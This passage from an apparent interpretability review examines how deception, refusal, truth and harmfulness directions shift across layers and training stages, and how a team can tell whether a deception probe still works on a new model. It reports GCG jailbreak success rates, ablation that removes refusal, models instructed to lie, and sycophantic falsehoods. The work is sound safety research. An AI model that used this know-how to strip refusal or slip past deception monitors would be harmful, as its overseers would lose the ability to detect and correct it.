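The tests described so far require the team to know which layer of the new model to use. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared two chat models with five versions fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial text. In each model, they searched for the layer and token whose difference-of-means direction best controlled refusal. The chosen layer changed in four of the five versions, by one or two layers in Llama-2 and from layer 31 to layer 21 in the medical version of Gemma-2.

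They then tried to restore refusal in the medical version of Llama-2, using either model's direction at either model's layer. They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests under GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that gets past refusal. Without any change, the attack succeeded 31% of the time:

| Direction | Attack success at layer 14 (base model's choice) | Attack success at layer 13 (fine-tuned model's choice) |
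|---|---|---|
| Base model's | 20% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned model's own | 27% | 25% |

The old direction at the new layer was by far the best of these four options. Subtracting the old direction from the new one and using the result at layer 13 also gave 4%, but made the model comply more often in two other tests. Chhabra and colleagues therefore used the old direction at the new layer in their remaining experiments. Testing the old direction only at its old layer would have greatly understated how well it carries over, and the model's "own" direction would have been a poor upper bound. Layer and checkpoint may therefore have to be compared together.

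The evidence for this choice comes from one fine-tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues changed a weight matrix W to W + αrrᵀW, which amplifies whatever the layer already writes along the direction r, whereas ordinary steering adds a fixed vector. They also took the two directions from different tokens, the last one in the prompt for the base model and the fifth from last for the fine-tuned model. They found that the base direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests better at the last token, where the model begins its answer. The base direction's advantage may therefore come partly from the token rather than the checkpoint. Extracting the fine-tuned model's direction at the last token and repeating the test would help separate the two effects.

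Some of the movement between layers could also be noise. If several layers score almost equally well, a small change can alter which one scores highest. Jiang saw this with probes, where the best layer depended on the random seed.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

A more basic objection is that there may be no separate safety direction to carry over. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, recorded activations for three sets of 5,000 prompts, one of maths problems and two of harmful prompts. They measured how much the main axes of variation in each set's activations overlapped with those of the other sets. If harmful prompts used a subspace of their own, the two harmful sets should have overlapped most with each other, but in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the maths problems.

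This is good evidence that harmful prompts don't occupy a separate part of activation space, but it doesn't rule out a direction that separates them from harmless ones. For example, both kinds of prompt could vary with a standard deviation of 5 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with harmful prompts centred on (0, 3) and harmless ones on (0, −3). Both sets would span the same plane, so their overlap would be 1, yet the second coordinate would separate them almost perfectly. The paper's activation results therefore don't establish its conclusion that safety is "not linearly separable".

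In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues make a narrower claim. They accept that steering can control refusal within one model, but reject the idea of a stable subspace that encodes only safety and that developers can edit without affecting usefulness. Their experiments on weights support this, because removing the parts of a fine-tuning update that lay in a supposed safety subspace reduced harmfulness and maths ability together. In their activation experiments, they compared prompts within each model, so the results don't test whether a direction carries over between checkpoints. But their objection gives the team a reason to check whether ablating the deception direction also harms performance on ordinary tasks.

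### All four tests on one direction

Suppose a team has a deception direction from layer 20 of its old model and wants to know what happened to it in the new one. The team runs both models on the same labelled transcripts and finds the new model's own deception direction at each layer from 16 to 24. It uses one set of prompts to choose the best layer and another for the final tests. Layer 20 is still the best.

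In the angle test, the cosine between the old and new deception directions is 0.58, and their split-half reliabilities are 0.85 and 0.80. Dividing the cosine by √(0.85 × 0.80) to correct for noise gives 0.70, or about 45°, so noise alone doesn't explain the turn. For the relations test, the team fits a rotation on general text and applies it to the old direction. This raises the corrected cosine to 0.96, or about 16°. After the same rotation, the old and new directions for sarcasm, harmfulness and formality differ by 12° to 20°, so the deception direction has turned along with everything else.

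In the readout test, the frozen probe has an AUC of 0.91 on the new model, compared with 0.97 for a refitted probe. Applying the rotation to the frozen probe raises its AUC to 0.96, but the alarm threshold still needs checking.

To test the effect, the team steers the new model on 200 questions that it normally answers honestly. The model answers 3% deceptively with no intervention, 2–6% with ten random directions, 47% with the old direction and 64% with the new model's own direction. The old direction has 44/61, or 72%, of the full effect. On 200 other questions that tempt the model to lie, it lies 50% of the time. Ablating the old direction at every layer reduces this to 31%, and ablating the new direction reduces it to 14%, so the old direction achieves 19/36, or 53%, of the full reduction. Given the cosine of 0.70 between the two directions, the old one would be expected to keep about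 70% of the steering effect and 49% of the ablation effect, so the rotation is enough to explain both losses. The interventions don't affect ordinary tasks.

These results are in the first row of the table. The other rows show what the team might have found instead:

| Reading | Corrected cosine, before and after the rotation | AUC, old probe and refitted probe | Deceptive answers when steered, old and own direction (3% without) | Deceptive answers after ablation, old and own direction (50% without) |
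|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned but intact | 0.70, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.97 | 47%, 64% | 31%, 14% |
| Readable but no longer used | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.97 | 4%, 5% | 49%, 50% |
| Replaced by a new direction | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.58, 0.97 | 5%, 64% | 49%, 14% |
| Lost | No stable new direction | 0.52, 0.54 | 4%, 4% | 49%, 49% |

If the direction has rotated but is otherwise intact, the team can apply the rotation and keep using it. If the model has replaced it, the team needs new labels and a new direction. The other two readings, that the model no longer uses the direction or that the concept is lost, are harder to establish because they rest on finding no effect. Before concluding that the model no longer uses the direction, the team should refit a probe after the ablation and look for backup copies. A concept that seems lost at layer 20 may have moved to another layer or token, or may no longer be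 linear, so the team should search other layers and tokens and try a nonlinear probe before deciding that it is gone.

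## How concept directions change from layer to layer

If a concept seems lost at layer 20, it may have moved to another layer, so the team also needs to know how a concept's direction changes across the layers of a single, unchanged model. The layer-12 and layer-20 directions for deception can differ by a large angle even though both separate deceptive from honest transcripts well. All layers of a network share coordinates, so the angle reflects a real difference between the directions. That difference could mean that the model has replaced the concept, added something to it, or rotated its whole representation space.

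### How additions turn a direction

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference of means at layer 20 equals the difference at layer 12 plus the average difference between what layers 13 to 20 add on deceptive and on honest transcripts. Suppose the layer-12 difference is (3, 0):

| Effect of later layers | They add | Difference at layer 20 | Cosine with layer 12 | Component along the old direction |
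|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen it | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | 1.00 | 6 |
| Add a new component | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 3 |
| Rotate it | (−1.2, 2.4) | (1.8, 2.4) | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Overwrite it | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | 0.00 | 0 |

Adding a new component turns the direction by 53° (a cosine of 0.60) but removes none of the original, so the two classes are still 3 apart along the layer-12 probe's direction. The probe works as well as before if the later layers add no variation along that direction. Rotating the original direction by the same angle without changing its length also gives a cosine of 0.60, but the classes are then only 60% as far apart along the probe's direction. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires measuring the component along the old direction as well as the cosine.

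Small additions build up quickly. If a layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to the current difference and half as long, the direction turns by 27°, so its cosine with the previous direction is 0.89. After 11 such layers, each adding a vector in a new direction, the cosine with the starting direction is only 0.29, even though no layer has removed anything.

### Turning while a concept forms

The largest measurement of this turning is in Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps*, which follows the difference-of-means direction for 17 concepts, including deception, sarcasm and authorization, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. It follows each direction through regions of layers that a companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), defines separately for each concept. At every layer, Henry divides the distance between the two class means by the spread within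 the classes. This separation rises and falls with depth, often more than once, and each region runs from one low point to the next, around a peak. The 493 combinations of model and concept have an average of 2.21 regions each.

The cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of a region averaged 0.285, an angle of 73°. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations. Directions computed separately from two halves of the sentence pairs had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven of the models, so the paper attributes the change in direction between layers to the representation rather than to noise.

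The noise floor of 0.970 comes from the layer where the classes are furthest apart, and the paper acknowledges that estimates at the start of a region are noisier. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the cosine of 0.285 between the directions at the first and last layers. If the last layer's direction has a reliability of 0.97, the first layer's would need a reliability of about 0.08 to reduce a true cosine of 1 to 0.285. Both directions also come from the same sentences, so their errors are partly correlated, which should raise the cosine.

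The average in *Geometric Evolution Maps* has other limitations. The paper estimates the direction separately at each layer, so its "rotation" is the difference between successive estimates, not the observed movement of a single direction. It takes absolute values of the cosines, which hides reversals, and scales every direction to length 1, which hides whether the original component survived. Longer regions also have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), so drawing the region boundaries differently would change the average even if the models stayed the same.

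The deception result needs particular care because human raters accepted those sentence pairs as valid only about 63% of the time. Many of the supposedly neutral sentences expressed the opposite of deception, so the measured direction may describe the contrast between deception and its opposite instead of the presence or absence of deception.

The paper calls the direction at the end of a region "settled", which seems too strong because the direction keeps turning. In the 598 regions that ended before the final layer, the cosine between this direction and the one a layer later averaged 0.828, which corresponds to a turn of 34°. That is smaller than the largest single-layer turn within a region, which averaged about 52°, but larger than the 29° per layer that Oskin measured in a small model.

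Ablation gives evidence that these directions affect later layers. Removing the settled direction just after its region reduced the separation at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The comparison left out 21 combinations, mostly from GPT-2 models, in which ablation did not reduce separation. Random directions are also a weak control, and the paper did not test whether ablation changed the model's behaviour.

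An earlier version of the paper also claimed that the layer just after a region, called the settling layer, was an especially good place to intervene. Ablation there beat ablation at the separation peak in 69.2% of combinations. But the settling layer is usually deeper than the peak, and ablating later gives the network fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. A first control for depth seemed to support the claim, since ablation at the settling layers did better in 94.5% of comparisons, but the control was unfair. It compared ablation at an average of 2.57 layers with ablation at a single layer that was usually much shallower.

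The revised version, from August 2026, matches each settling layer with a control layer at about the same depth. The win rate then falls to 53.3%, indistinguishable from chance, and the paper withdraws the claim. The new control is also imperfect because the last region of a concept has no layers after it, so most comparisons had to use at least one control layer from inside a region. Still, there is no good evidence that settling matters once depth is accounted for, so the team should choose its layer by testing on held-out transcripts.

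Steering may require more than one direction. The paper mentions a small pilot on sentiment in one Qwen model. A single fixed direction had almost no effect in the deep layers, while using each layer's own direction had the strongest effect. The pilot did not include an independent check that the model's text stayed coherent at the strongest setting, so this result is only preliminary.

### A space that turns together

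Gangloff followed vectors for mathematical concepts through four models and found a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers. The cosine of 0.285 in *Geometric Evolution Maps* is measured across a whole region, which could explain much of the gap between the two results. The 29 models in that paper have about 28 layers on average, and the regions together cover the full depth, so a region spans roughly 12 layers. Eleven steps with a cosine of 0.89 each would give about 0.28 overall if each step turned the vector in a new direction.

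The methods also differ. A region starts where the concept is hardest to separate, so even modest additions can change the concept's direction a lot. Gangloff subtracts the average over all concepts and uses 35 to 90 texts per concept instead of 250 sentence pairs. Its vectors are noisier, with a split-half reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers.

The same texts supply the activations at every layer, and the residual stream carries their sampling errors forward, so this noise does not lower the cosine between layers in the usual way. Correcting for noise by dividing 0.89 by 0.70 would give an impossible cosine of 1.27. Gangloff also built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. Their vectors contain only sampling noise, yet they turned at the same rate as the real concept vectors. A turn of about 27° per layer is therefore a general property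 of the residual stream in these models.

The similarities between concepts barely changed from layer to layer. Gangloff measured the similarity of every pair of concepts at each layer, and these values had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. A rotation fitted on three quarters of the concepts also predicted how the remaining quarter moved. For layers four apart, the predicted and actual vectors had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 if the vectors were assumed not to move. Most of the rotation is therefore shared across concepts, as Oskin also found. The remaining angle of 24° to 38° between the predicted and actual vectors may include movement specific to each concept as well as errors in the fitted rotation.

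Gangloff notes that shared noise can inflate both results. If sampling errors rotate along with everything else between layers, the relations between the noisy vectors will also persist. The team can avoid this as with checkpoints, by fitting the layer-12 directions on one half of the transcripts and the layer-20 directions on the other.

The cosines between layers also fell into three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth in all four models, or near layers 8 and 22 in a 32-layer model. A probe would therefore probably carry over better from layer 12 to layer 20 than from layer 20 to layer 28. However, this pattern comes from mathematical texts and may differ for deception.

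### Several directions under one label

A direction can also turn because it mixes several components and the mixture changes. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to build steering directions for risk-taking in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Directions based on descriptions of risk-loving people changed the models' answers to personality questionnaires but had no reliable effect on their choices in two gambling tasks. Directions based on the models' own choices strongly affected those choices but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

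At the same layer, the directions that changed questionnaire answers were nearly perpendicular to those that changed choices. Each kind kept 92–102% of its effect after Kocielnik and colleagues removed its overlap with the other. "Risk-taking" therefore covers at least two things that an experimenter can steer separately. If a difference of means contains both in the proportions (3, 1) at layer 12 and (1, 3) at layer 20, its cosine between the layers is 0.6, although neither component has turned. A shared rotation could not explain this change, and calling it a rotation of "the risk direction" would be misleading.

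### True and false when the model lies

Truth directions change in a way that rotation of the whole space cannot explain. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements with instructions to either answer honestly or lie. They computed the direction from false to true statements separately for each instruction, using only trials in which the model obeyed. They compared the two directions at the same layer, so any rotation of the whole space cancels out.

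In the early layers, the two directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9, the cosine between them fell through zero and ended near −1. The same happened when the model had to judge left and right from another person's position. The directions also moved apart in role-plays that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as selling a product.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation of the truth direction, but simple addition could produce it too. Suppose the first coordinate represents whether the statement is true, and the second whether the model will answer "True". The difference between true and false statements is then (3, a) when the model is honest and (3, −a) when it lies, where a is the strength of the answer signal. The cosine between them is

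(9 − a²) / (9 + a²)

As the answer signal grows from 0 to 3 to 9 in later layers, the cosine falls from 1 to 0 to −0.8. The truth component stays at 3 throughout, and neither coordinate axis rotates.

An intervention by Yang and colleagues fits this account. They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in honest runs with those heads' average outputs from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads, concentrated in layers 13 to 15, produced most of the change in the model's answers, and the truth direction moved along with the answers. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause, without claiming that one causes the other. Heads that help determine the answer would be such a common cause.

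Their statistical test supports the main result but not all of their comparisons. They scored each task by the largest fall in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half, then repeated the calculation 10,000 times with shuffled true/false labels:

| Task | Average score (2 is a complete reversal) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
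| Judging left and right from another position | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's false opinion | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Answering wrongly from lack of knowledge | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The result for lying is very unlikely to be due to chance. For agreeing with the user, shuffled labels gave a score at least as high 63% of the time, so the test doesn't support rotation for that concept. The last task was meant to be a control without rotation, but its score was significant. As with CKA, searching many pairs of layers inflates the scores, so each score is hard to interpret without the shuffled-label scores for the same task.

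*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same Llama model, found changes at similar depths. It compared the average sparse-autoencoder features produced by truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Truthful and neutral instructions produced similar features at every layer, while deceptive ones produced clearly different features, with the sharpest change between layers 10 and 16. The study included no causal test, and part of the difference could be a response to the wording, since only the deceptive prompt called the model "dishonest".

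Long and colleagues also trained probes at every layer to predict the answer each instruction called for. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct for every instruction. They infer that the model encodes its decision by the middle layers while preserving the facts. But for any one instruction, the required answer either always matches the truth or always contradicts it. A probe for the required answer is therefore also a probe for the truth, possibly with its sign reversed, so its accuracy can't show which of the two the model represents.

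### One concept or a chain of variables

If a concept's direction changes between layers 12 and 20, the two layers may represent the same concept in a coordinate system that has rotated between them. Or they may represent different variables that are correlated in the training data, such as "this statement is false" at layer 12 and "the answer will be 'False'" at layer 20.

The mathematical concepts fit the turning coordinate system well, because even random averages turned at the same rate and one rotation predicted the movement of held-out concepts. The lying results are better evidence for a chain of variables. This difference would make sense if later layers can mostly keep representing a text's topic in the same way, but must convert a judgement about truth into an answer.

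Ablation can't easily show whether later layers inherit the same concept or compute a new variable from the old one. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports that in 37 of 42 cases across three models, ablating a concept's directions in its earlier regions reduced its separation in the deepest region. Either process would produce this result.

A better test uses inputs on which the candidate variables disagree:

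| Statement | Instruction | Model's answer | Is the model lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Be honest | "True" | No |
| False | Be honest | "False" | No |
| True | Lie | "False" | Yes |
| False | Lie | "True" | Yes |
| True | Lie | "True" | No |
| False | Lie | "False" | No |

If every trial instructs the model to be honest, a truth direction and an answer direction rank the trials the same way. To separate them, the team can fit a direction on honest trials at each layer, map the layer-12 direction to layer 20 with a rotation fitted on general text, and use both directions to rank trials of all six kinds. If the rankings match, the layers probably represent the same concept in rotated coordinates. If the mapped direction tracks the truth of the statement and the layer-20 direction tracks the model's answer, the layers represent different variables. The team should not fit the rotation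 on honest trials alone, because that rotation could map the truth direction onto the answer direction.

The truth signal may also persist while the answer signal grows beside it, which would make both readings partly right. In the earlier example, the average of the honest difference (3, a) and the lying difference (3, −a) is the truth component, (3, 0). Subtracting the lying difference from the honest one and halving the result gives the answer component, (0, a). The team can calculate both components at every layer. If the truth component is still present at layer 20 and the shared rotation explains its movement, the model has added the answer without replacing the truth. If the truth component has disappeared, the answer has probably replaced it.

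The last two rows of the table matter most for a deception alarm. Yang and colleagues found that when the model failed to lie when instructed to, its activations still resembled those of successful lies along the direction that separates honest from lying trials. A probe trained on that contrast may therefore detect the instruction to lie and raise false alarms on truthful answers. Such trials are easy to collect from some models. When Long and colleagues told models to lie about simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still answered 10% of them correctly and Mistral-7B 92%.

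## How concept directions change during training

Concept directions change during training as well as across layers. Researchers can use checkpoints from throughout training to find when a concept direction first appears and which stages change it. Much of the evidence comes from OLMo, a family of open models with public checkpoints from pretraining and each stage of post-training.

### Harmfulness directions during pretraining

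In an August 2026 report, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the final chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed a direction for each of seven categories of harmful prompt, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. All activations came from layer 15, where a general harmfulness direction worked best in the final model.

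The cosines between checkpoints fell into three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the released base model, and post-training. Directions within a block were similar, and the similarity dropped steeply at the boundaries. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at first and 100,000 apart later, so a gradual change across a wide gap could look sudden. Within pretraining, however, the steep drops fall between evenly spaced checkpoints. The largest shift came between the base model and the first post-trained model, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Maruyama and Pace don't know how many training steps separate those two models, so they can't rule out that a wide gap explains the size of that shift.

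The directions for all seven categories moved at nearly the same times, and so did the mean activation on harmless prompts. Maruyama and Pace infer that training reshapes the whole space and moves the harm directions with it. This is plausible, but some of the agreement comes from the method, which computes each direction by subtracting a mean over harmless prompts from the same source. Suppose two harm categories have means (4, 1) and (4, −1) and the harmless mean is (0, 0). If training moves only the harmless mean, to (0, 4), the two directions become (4, −3) and (4, −5). Both directions have turned clockwise, by 51° and 37°, although neither harm category's mean has moved.

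Fitting a rotation on general text would help separate the two explanations, but Maruyama and Pace do not run that test. McCann successfully fitted one rotation between distant Pythia checkpoints, so a shared rotation is plausible here too.

The relations between categories were much more stable than the directions. The cosine between each category and general harmfulness changed sharply in about the first 1,000 steps, then stayed nearly flat. Violence stayed close to general harmfulness and privacy violations stayed far from it, though privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer at SFT. But some of this arrangement was already present in the randomly initialized network, before it had learned anything about harm.

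### High accuracy in an untrained network

In the same random network, the harmfulness directions separated held-out harmful and harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9. An untrained network can do this because it gives each token its own random vector, and the residual stream carries those vectors forward. If "bomb" appears only in the harmful prompts, the difference of means includes the vector for "bomb", and new prompts with that word get a high score.

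Maruyama and Pace tested this explanation by changing the test prompts:

| Test prompts | AUC at or near the random starting weights |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same datasets | About 0.9 |
| The same prompts rewritten with different words | About 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories, still near the maximum for violence and privacy |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same structure | Near 0.5 |
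| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with a different structure | High again at some early checkpoints |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. When the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in structure, the AUC was near chance in the untrained network and rose during training, as expected if the model is learning the concept. The directions could use sentence form as a cue when the harmless prompts were paraphrases with a different structure. The violence and privacy prompts must also have retained some cue after the rewriting, since the untrained network could still separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

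High accuracy at an early checkpoint doesn't prove that the model already represents the concept, because the direction may be tracking particular words. Directions from two early checkpoints may also have a high cosine similarity because they track the same words. Researchers using crosscoders found a similar pattern in Pythia, where features for word pieces mattered early in training and grammatical features mattered later.

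Maruyama and Pace also randomly reassigned the training labels 20 times and fitted directions each time. The average AUC was 0.51, but the spread grew at later checkpoints, where a single run could score high or low by chance. Late in training, activations vary along a few strong directions, and even a meaningless direction can line up with one of them. A team that tests an old direction on a late checkpoint should compare its AUC with both this spread and 0.5.

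### Truth becomes easier to read

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses test statements whose wording gives fewer cues about whether they are true. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The false answer is true of someone else, so it is also plausible in that position. In another model family, Qwen2.5, first-layer probes scored close to chance on these statements, which suggests that the words alone reveal little.

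They fitted a new probe at each OLMo 3 checkpoint with a million labels and measured its error, defined as 1 minus the AUC:

| Checkpoint | Error, 7B model | Error, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 steps (32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first stage of pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

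For the 7B model, the AUC for truth rose from 0.714 after 10,000 steps to 0.889 in the base model. Unlike harmfulness in Maruyama and Pace's first test, truth started well below the maximum and took most of pretraining to become easy to read.

Post-training reduced probe error a little further, and nearly all of that reduction came during SFT. The three post-trained versions of each model had errors within 0.002 of one another. The reduction was larger when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, error on the 7B model fell from 0.21 before post-training to between 0.14 and 0.16 afterward. A team refitting a probe after post-training may therefore need fewer labels than it did for the base model.

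Because Wu and Wei fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, their results don't show whether the truth direction stayed the same. An error of 0.15 at one checkpoint and 0.11 at the next could come from the same direction separating the classes better at the second checkpoint, or from two perpendicular directions.

### When early directions start to carry over

Maruyama and Pace tested fixed directions by taking a general harmfulness direction from one checkpoint and scoring it on all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but worked less well on the post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and the post-trained models. Directions from the post-trained models also worked on checkpoints as far back as about step 80,000.

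This suggests that a reusable harmfulness direction forms fairly early in a run of more than 900,000 steps. But these tests used the original prompts, which contain word cues. The direction from the random network scored poorly on early checkpoints and well on later ones, even though that network had no concept of harm. Repeating the test on the matched prompts would show how much of the transfer depends on meaning.

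Steering gives better evidence. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the final chat model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions made its answers incoherent, and even after rescaling they didn't control refusal reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate predictably, though modestly. Directions from post-trained models had much larger effects. The rescaled early directions are a partial control, because they show that not every vector of that size controls refusal reliably.

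Adding the harmfulness direction could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only a little. Maruyama and Pace suggest that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal.

### What post-training does to truth and refusal

Du and colleagues provide the clearest contrast between a direction that survives post-training and one that does not. For truth, they measured steering as a share of the largest possible change in the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Steering the Llama-3.1-8B chat model with the base model's direction achieved 0.66 to 0.90 of that change across six datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the chat model's own direction. In the SFT model, the base direction steered slightly better than the model's own on all six. The researchers added the vectors at their original lengths, so the base direction's small advantage may simply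 reflect a longer vector. The results for Mistral-7B were similar.

For refusal, they ablated a direction on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. The scores are the share of answers that began with a refusal phrase:

| Model under test | Direction | Harmful requests, after ablation | Harmless requests, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Base | Its own | 0.17 | 0.59 |
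| SFT | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SFT | Its own | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SFT | Base model's | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Chat | None | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Chat | Its own | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Chat | SFT model's | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Chat | Base model's | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Using the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusal score on harmful requests from 0.98 to 0.01, while using the base model's direction cut it only to 0.95. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and report the same pattern in Qwen and Gemma models.

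The SFT model's direction lowered the chat model's refusals to 0.36 and raised its refusal of harmless requests to 0.98, even though the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the chat model. The SFT model's developers fine-tuned the same base model on a different, public dataset called Tulu 3. The two separately fine-tuned models therefore represent refusal far more similarly to each other than either does to the base model.

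The low cosine between the base and post-trained refusal directions is harder to interpret. For each model, Du and colleagues tried every layer and token position and kept the most effective direction. If the chosen layers differed between models, part of the angle comes from that difference, since directions can turn by nearly 30° from one layer to the next. Comparing all the models at the same layer and token position would remove this doubt.

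### After the first fine-tune

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked a different concept through OLMo 3's training: whether the model is being tested or is talking to a real user. They computed a difference of means from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They repeated this for the base model, the SFT stage, a version tuned on preferences (DPO) and the final reasoning model (Think).

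The directions from the three post-trained stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, or angles of less than 4°. Their cosines with the base direction were only 0.72 (about 44°) in the 7B model and 0.83 (about 34°) in the 32B model. All stages used the same 16 pairs, so they share some sampling error, and the cosine of 0.998 is probably somewhat too high. Shared error would tend to raise the cosines with the base direction too, so it can't explain why those are lower. The chat format might explain the difference, since a model first learns during SFT to treat the markers around a user's message as meaningful.

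Later training barely changed the concept's direction, but it did change how much the models responded to it. Heidari and colleagues steered each model at every training stage and had another model rate how clearly the answers mentioned being tested. In the 7B model, the largest effect grew from stage to stage. In the 32B model, it was highest at the base stage, lower after SFT and DPO, and higher again in the reasoning model. A steering strength chosen at one stage may therefore be wrong for the next.

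Refusal directions in an older and smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, also settled early in post-training. Labunets (2026) found in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that the base model rarely refused harmful requests, and that ablating its supposed refusal direction had almost no effect. The four post-trained checkpoints, from SFT to the final model, refused nearly all of the 60 test requests, and their refusal directions were closely aligned at every layer. But ablation reduced refusal much less in the SFT checkpoint than in the later ones, so here too the direction's effect changed more than its angle.

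### How refusal training can create a direction

Labunets also proposes a reason why refusal depends so heavily on one direction: many refusals in the training data begin with the same word. At the last layer, each possible next token k has an output vector w_k, and the model gives it a probability p_k. If the correct next token is r, the change in the activation that lowers the loss fastest is proportional to

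w_r − Σ p_k w_k

Suppose the model, about to answer a harmful request, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "I" 0.1. If the training answer begins "I can't help", the expression becomes 0.9 × (w_I − w_Sure). Training on any harmful request for which the model makes a similar prediction pushes the activation along nearly the same line, whatever the request is about.

Training changes activations indirectly, by changing weights, so Labunets took small training steps on the finished chat model and measured how its activations moved. At a middle layer, steps on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction towards refusal, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The main axis of movement had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about ±0.02 for random directions in this 2048-dimensional space. This is good evidence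 that refusal training can produce such a direction, but the experiment measured new steps on a finished model, not the steps that originally trained it.

The account also predicts that more varied refusals will spread the change over more directions. Labunets fine-tuned the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening tokens across the refusals from 1 to 16, and stopped each run once the model refused about 60% of the questions. Ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal when the openings were more varied. The experiment is small, but it suggests that even the choice of first word in the training answers can affect how well a one-direction test of refusal works.

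### Different training methods, different refusal directions

If refusal training creates the refusal direction, different training methods should create different directions. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

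All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from one another's. In every model, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. In the late layers of Gemma, the cosine between SFT and ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between these two directions. The bootstrap cosines for Gemma were above 0.9, which corresponds to a reliability of at least about 0.89 after allowing for the error that resamples share. Dividing 0.72 by 0.89 gives a corrected cosine of 0.81, which is still an angle of about 36°.

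Reasoning-based training may stand out partly because of where refusal begins. After it, the Gemma and Qwen models start every answer, including refusals, with a marker for their reasoning. Researchers usually look for refusal in an activation at the end of the prompt, but in these models that activation comes before the marker instead of the first word of a refusal. The decision to refuse may form later, during the reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model often refused harmful requests without the marker and its direction still differed. ORPO and SFT also differed somewhat in data as well as training method, with about 11,000 prompts for ORPO and 20,000 for SFT.

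The angles predicted behaviour poorly. SFT and ORPO produced the most similar directions, but their models differed most in how often they gave harmful answers. On a standard set of attacks, the Llama and Gemma models gave harmful answers 31–34% of the time after SFT, 7–8% after reasoning-based training and 0–1% after ORPO.

### Sycophancy moves away from other falsehoods

The stability that Du and colleagues found for truth in simple factual statements doesn't extend to every kind of falsehood. Ying and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, and tested them on sycophantic lies about science and maths questions in base and chat models. The AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model.

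If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.74 means the two class means are 0.91 standard deviations apart. AUCs of 0.62 and 0.59 correspond to distances of 0.43 and 0.32 standard deviations, so post-training removed more than half of the separation.

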